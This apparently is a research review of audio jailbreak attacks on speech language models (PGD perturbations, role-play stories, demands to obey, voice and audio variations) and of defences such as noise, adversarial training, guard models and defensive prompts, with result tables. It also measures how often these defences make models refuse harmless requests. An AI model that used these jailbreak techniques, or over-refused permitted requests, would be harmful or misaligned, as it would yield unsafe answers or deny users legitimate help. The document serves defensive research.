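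In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) tested added noise as a defence on models they built at Amazon. Each model combined a speech encoder with an older language model, either Flan-T5-XL or Mistral-7B. They recorded 15 people reading 180 harmful questions, each at two sampling rates. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was both unsafe and relevant to the question.

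The attacker had full access to the model and used up to 100 steps of PGD. Peri and colleagues did not limit the size of the perturbation because, even without a limit, the attack succeeded with perturbations more than 60 dB quieter than the speech. Random noise of similar loudness produced harmful answers to at most 5% of the questions that the models had originally handled safely.

The defence adds white Gaussian noise to the recording once, without voting over several copies. The table gives results for an attacker who did not account for the noise. The noise levels are in decibels below the speech level, and the last three columns show how many of 100 harmless questions got a helpful answer.

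| Language model | Attack success, no noise | 60 dB | 30 dB | Helpful answers, no noise | 60 dB | 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 90.9% | 8.1% | 0.6% | 42 | 35 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 79 | 70 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B, safety-tuned on text first | 93.9% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 81 | 73 | 69 |

Adding noise about as quiet as the perturbation stopped most attacks. This probably reflects a weakness in the attack more than the strength of the defence. The attack ended as soon as the model gave a harmful answer, so the perturbation was only just enough to stop the model refusing, and a slight further change could make it refuse again.

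Peri and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew of the defence, using the Flan-T5-XL model with defensive noise 24 dB below the speech. The attack succeeded on 68.2% of the questions, compared with 2.5% when the attacker ignored the noise. The attacker's perturbation was only 10 dB below the speech on average. Its amplitude was about 300 times that of the perturbation that broke the undefended model, and five times that of the defender's noise.

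Peri and colleagues take the louder perturbation as evidence that the noise gives some robustness. That is reasonable if the audio has to go unnoticed by a listener, but the noise hardly protects against a user who attacks the model himself. They also note that an attacker who can run more than 100 steps might succeed more often. They do not mention averaging the gradient over several noise patterns, which would probably strengthen the attack further.

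The noise also made the models less helpful. Peri and colleagues say that models with strong helpfulness lost at most 15%, which fits the drop from 81 to 69 helpful answers. Flan-T5-XL lost 12 of its 42 helpful answers, or 29%. Peri and colleagues give no helpfulness figure for noise at 24 dB, the level used in the adaptive test.

Adding random noise as a defence can itself cause a model to give harmful answers. Peri and colleagues added random noise to each recording three times and counted a failure if any of the three answers was harmful. SpeechGPT, a public model, failed on about a fifth of the questions it had originally handled safely, whereas perturbations transferred from their own models succeeded on only 6% to 10%. If a model like this were defended with random noise, a user could get harmful answers just by repeating a question, because the defence would add new noise each time.

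### Later tests of noise

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) repeated the noise test on Qwen2-Audio, using synthetic speech in three voices. Without a defence, PGD succeeded on about 79% of 246 harmful questions. The table compares a denoiser, which cleans the recording, with three levels of added white noise, given on a scale where 1 is the loudest possible sample. The WERs are for the clean and the more difficult LibriSpeech test sets. A language model scored answer quality from 1 to 10.

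| Processing | Attacks stopped | WER, clean set | WER, difficult set | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Noise, 0.02 | 97.6% | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| Noise, 0.06 | 98.6% | 15.56% | 40.64% | 5.47 |
| Noise, 0.10 | 95.9% | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |
| Denoiser | 99.2% | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |

Even the weakest noise nearly tripled the WER on clean speech and quadrupled it on difficult speech, so the side effects are more serious than *SpeechGuard* suggested. More noise did not clearly improve protection. The denoiser stopped slightly more attacks than any level of noise and did less damage.

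Djanibekov and colleagues write that their defences hold up against a highly capable attacker with access to the model's gradients, but they computed the attacks on the undefended model. Their results therefore cover only an attacker who ignores the noise or the denoiser. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the answer lacked certain phrases that signal agreement, so nonsense could pass as a safe answer. This matters for a model that misrecognises a quarter of the words.

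Their proposed defence changes the model's internal activations instead of its input. It preserved answer quality better than adding noise did, but the security test used activations from the unattacked recording, which a real defender would not have.

Voting over noisy copies could extend the noise defence, but free-text answers, like transcripts, rarely match word for word. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects ten answers, nine to noisy copies and one to the original input. It turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, splits the vectors into two groups, and returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger group. This works only if the attack fails on most of the copies, which an attacker who knows about the defence would try to prevent.

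Su and colleagues designed the method for images and audio but tested it only on images, leaving audio tests for future work. The method reduced attack success from 41% to 24% on one model and from 3.5% to 1.8% on another.

### Adversarial training with refusals

Peri and colleagues (2024) considered adversarial training impractical for large language models because of the computation it needs. Some of the same researchers tried it a year later in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025). They limited the computation by attacking only harmful questions, which made up 4 hours of synthetic speech, and leaving up to 150 hours of harmless questions unaltered. They also trained only small matrices added to the language model.

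The training alternates between the two kinds of data. In one pass, PGD perturbs each harmful question x to make an answer that agrees to help, y_agree, more likely, and the model then learns to give a refusal, y_refuse, to the perturbed question:

- the attack looks for the δ that minimises L(f(x + δ), y_agree)
- the training looks for the weights that minimise L(f(x + δ), y_refuse)

In the next pass, the model learns to give helpful answers to harmless questions, so that it does not start refusing everything.

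The attacker looks for a perturbation that makes an agreeing answer most likely, and the developer trains the model to refuse, whereas the usual min-max objective uses the same answer in both steps. The perturbation that makes agreement most likely may not be the one that makes refusal least likely, and the attack covers only some of the harmful answers in H. The paper's formula uses the agreeing answer in both steps, which would train the model to comply, but its algorithm correctly uses the refusal in the training step.

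Alexos and colleagues tested two sizes of FLAN-T5 on 66 synthetic harmful questions kept out of the training data. The attacker had full access to each trained model and used 50 steps of PGD. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| Training | Harmless speech | Unsafe answers, 3 billion parameters | Unsafe answers, 800 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions only | 150 hours | 87.9% | 95.5% |
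| Ordinary safety tuning | 150 hours | 51.5% | 92.4% |
| Adversarial training | 150 hours | 28.8% | 80.3% |
| Adversarial training | 50 hours | 39.4% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial training | 25 hours | 81.8% | 74.2% |

Adversarial training on the larger model cut the share of unsafe answers under attack by almost half compared with ordinary safety tuning, which used the same harmful questions without perturbations. Without an attack, the adversarially trained model gave no unsafe answers, compared with 3% after safety tuning. The improvement depended heavily on the other training data, since with only 25 hours of harmless speech the larger model did worse after adversarial training than after ordinary safety tuning.

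The abstract reports relative safety gains of 45% to 300%. The high figure comes from the smaller model, whose share of safe answers under attack rose from 7.6% to 33.3% with the best mixture of data, leaving two-thirds still unsafe.

With 66 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The gap between safety tuning and the best adversarial training is probably real, but some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The judge's errors are a larger problem. When Alexos and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 100 answers, it caught only 65% of the unsafe ones. The judge flagged 19 of the 66 answers from the best model. If it missed unsafe answers at the same rate and flagged no safe ones, about 29 were unsafe, or 44% instead of 28.8%.

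Adversarial training hardly increased the attacker's work. Successful attacks on the best model took 19 steps on average, compared with 17 after safety tuning.

Alexos and colleagues do not report how much the training reduced helpfulness. They measured whether answers were relevant to the harmful questions, and this rose from 83% to 86%. A refusal can count as a relevant answer, and the figure does not cover harmless questions. The training on harmless speech should limit the loss of helpfulness, but without a test on harmless questions, nobody can tell whether the model became safer partly by refusing more requests of every kind.

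The study varied only the strength of PGD, so it also leaves open how the model handles attacks absent from its training. The share of the best model's answers that were unsafe rose from 6% with the smallest steps to 29% with the largest. Running the attack for up to 100 steps made little further difference for most models. The training and the tests both used synthetic voices and the same kind of agreeing answer, so an attacker who aimed for a different kind of harmful answer might do better.

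The closest comparison with noise as a defence is Peri's adaptive test on a model with the same language component, in which 68.2% of attacks succeeded. Adversarial training appears to work better, with 28.8% of attacks succeeding, but the two studies used different questions, numbers of steps and definitions of success.

### Attacks that are not small perturbations

In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of jailbreak on ten open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests into synthetic speech. None of the attacks used gradients or needed access to the models' parameters.

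Three of the attacks changed the words of the request, by openly demanding obedience, presenting the request as part of a story or role-play, or surrounding it with harmless tasks. A fourth varied how the voice sounded, including its accent, emotion and apparent age, and the fifth applied ordinary audio processing such as compression or a change of pitch. The table gives attack success averaged over the ten models. The guard is VoiceShield, a separate model that screens recordings, and the defensive prompt is a written instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

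| Attack | No defence | Guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Open demand to obey | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Varied speaking traits, 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary audio processing, 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | **17.1%** | **30.7%** | **46.1%** |

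When varying speaking traits, the attacker had 20 tries per request and needed only one to succeed, whereas a story had a single try, so stories may well be the stronger attack per attempt. The variations also included translation into nine other languages, so some of the 45.8% may come from weaker safety training in those languages rather than the sound of the voice.

The usual argument for adding noise or training within a budget assumes that an attack makes a small change to an existing waveform, which neither attack does. A story told in a normal voice doesn't depend on precise sample values, so noise that leaves harmless speech intelligible to the model will leave the story intelligible too. The same sentence in another accent differs from the original at almost every sample, so it lies far outside a training budget or a certified radius.

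In this comparison, attackers also used noise and compression, which were among the ordinary kinds of processing that raised attack success from 7.1% to 22.3% over 20 tries. A defender who applies such processing to every recording could occasionally turn a refusal into a harmful answer, as random noise did with SpeechGPT.

Feng and colleagues did not test adversarial training, added noise or white-box attacks that adapt to a defence. We can therefore only infer, though strongly, that the data-based defences would do little against stories and changes of voice. Adversarial training could cover more if developers trained the model on such requests paired with refusals, but this would teach it which requests to refuse rather than how to resist a perturbation.

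A guard model can learn from a wider range of attacks in the same way. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) trains one on attacks that combine speech with other audio. These attacks succeeded 81.50% of the time on Qwen3-Omni, against 8.94% for an earlier audio attack. The paper reports that the guard also stopped kinds of attack absent from its training data, but the guard is a second model and does not make the speech model itself more robust.

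### The cost of refusing harmless requests

Both defences in Feng's comparison made the models refuse more harmless requests. The defensive prompt protected the models much better than the guard against most of the attacks, but with it the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Some of these requests involved sensitive subjects, such as a story about a drug user, so the models would probably refuse less often in everyday conversation.

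The trade-off depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack that varies the speaking traits, and the harmless requests resemble those in the test. The defensive prompt would prevent 0.36 harmful answers per 1,000 requests and cause about 290 additional refusals of harmless requests, or roughly 800 for each harmful answer prevented. A developer might still accept this if a single harmful answer could contribute to serious injury, but not for a general voice assistant.

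The results behind these averages vary widely between models. Without a defence, MOSS-Audio-4B looked the safest, with an average attack success of 5.3%, but it refused 56% of the harmless requests. Voxtral-Small refused only 1% of the harmless requests, but 54% of the attacks on it succeeded. The defensive prompt raised its refusals of harmless requests to 51%, and the success of attacks that hid the request among harmless tasks rose from 39% to 50%. On MiDashengLM, the same prompt cut average attack success from 32% to 11%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5% to 14%.

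The studies of noise and adversarial training do not separately report how often models refuse harmless questions. Peri's count of helpful answers only partly measures this, since an answer can also be unhelpful because the model misrecognised the question.
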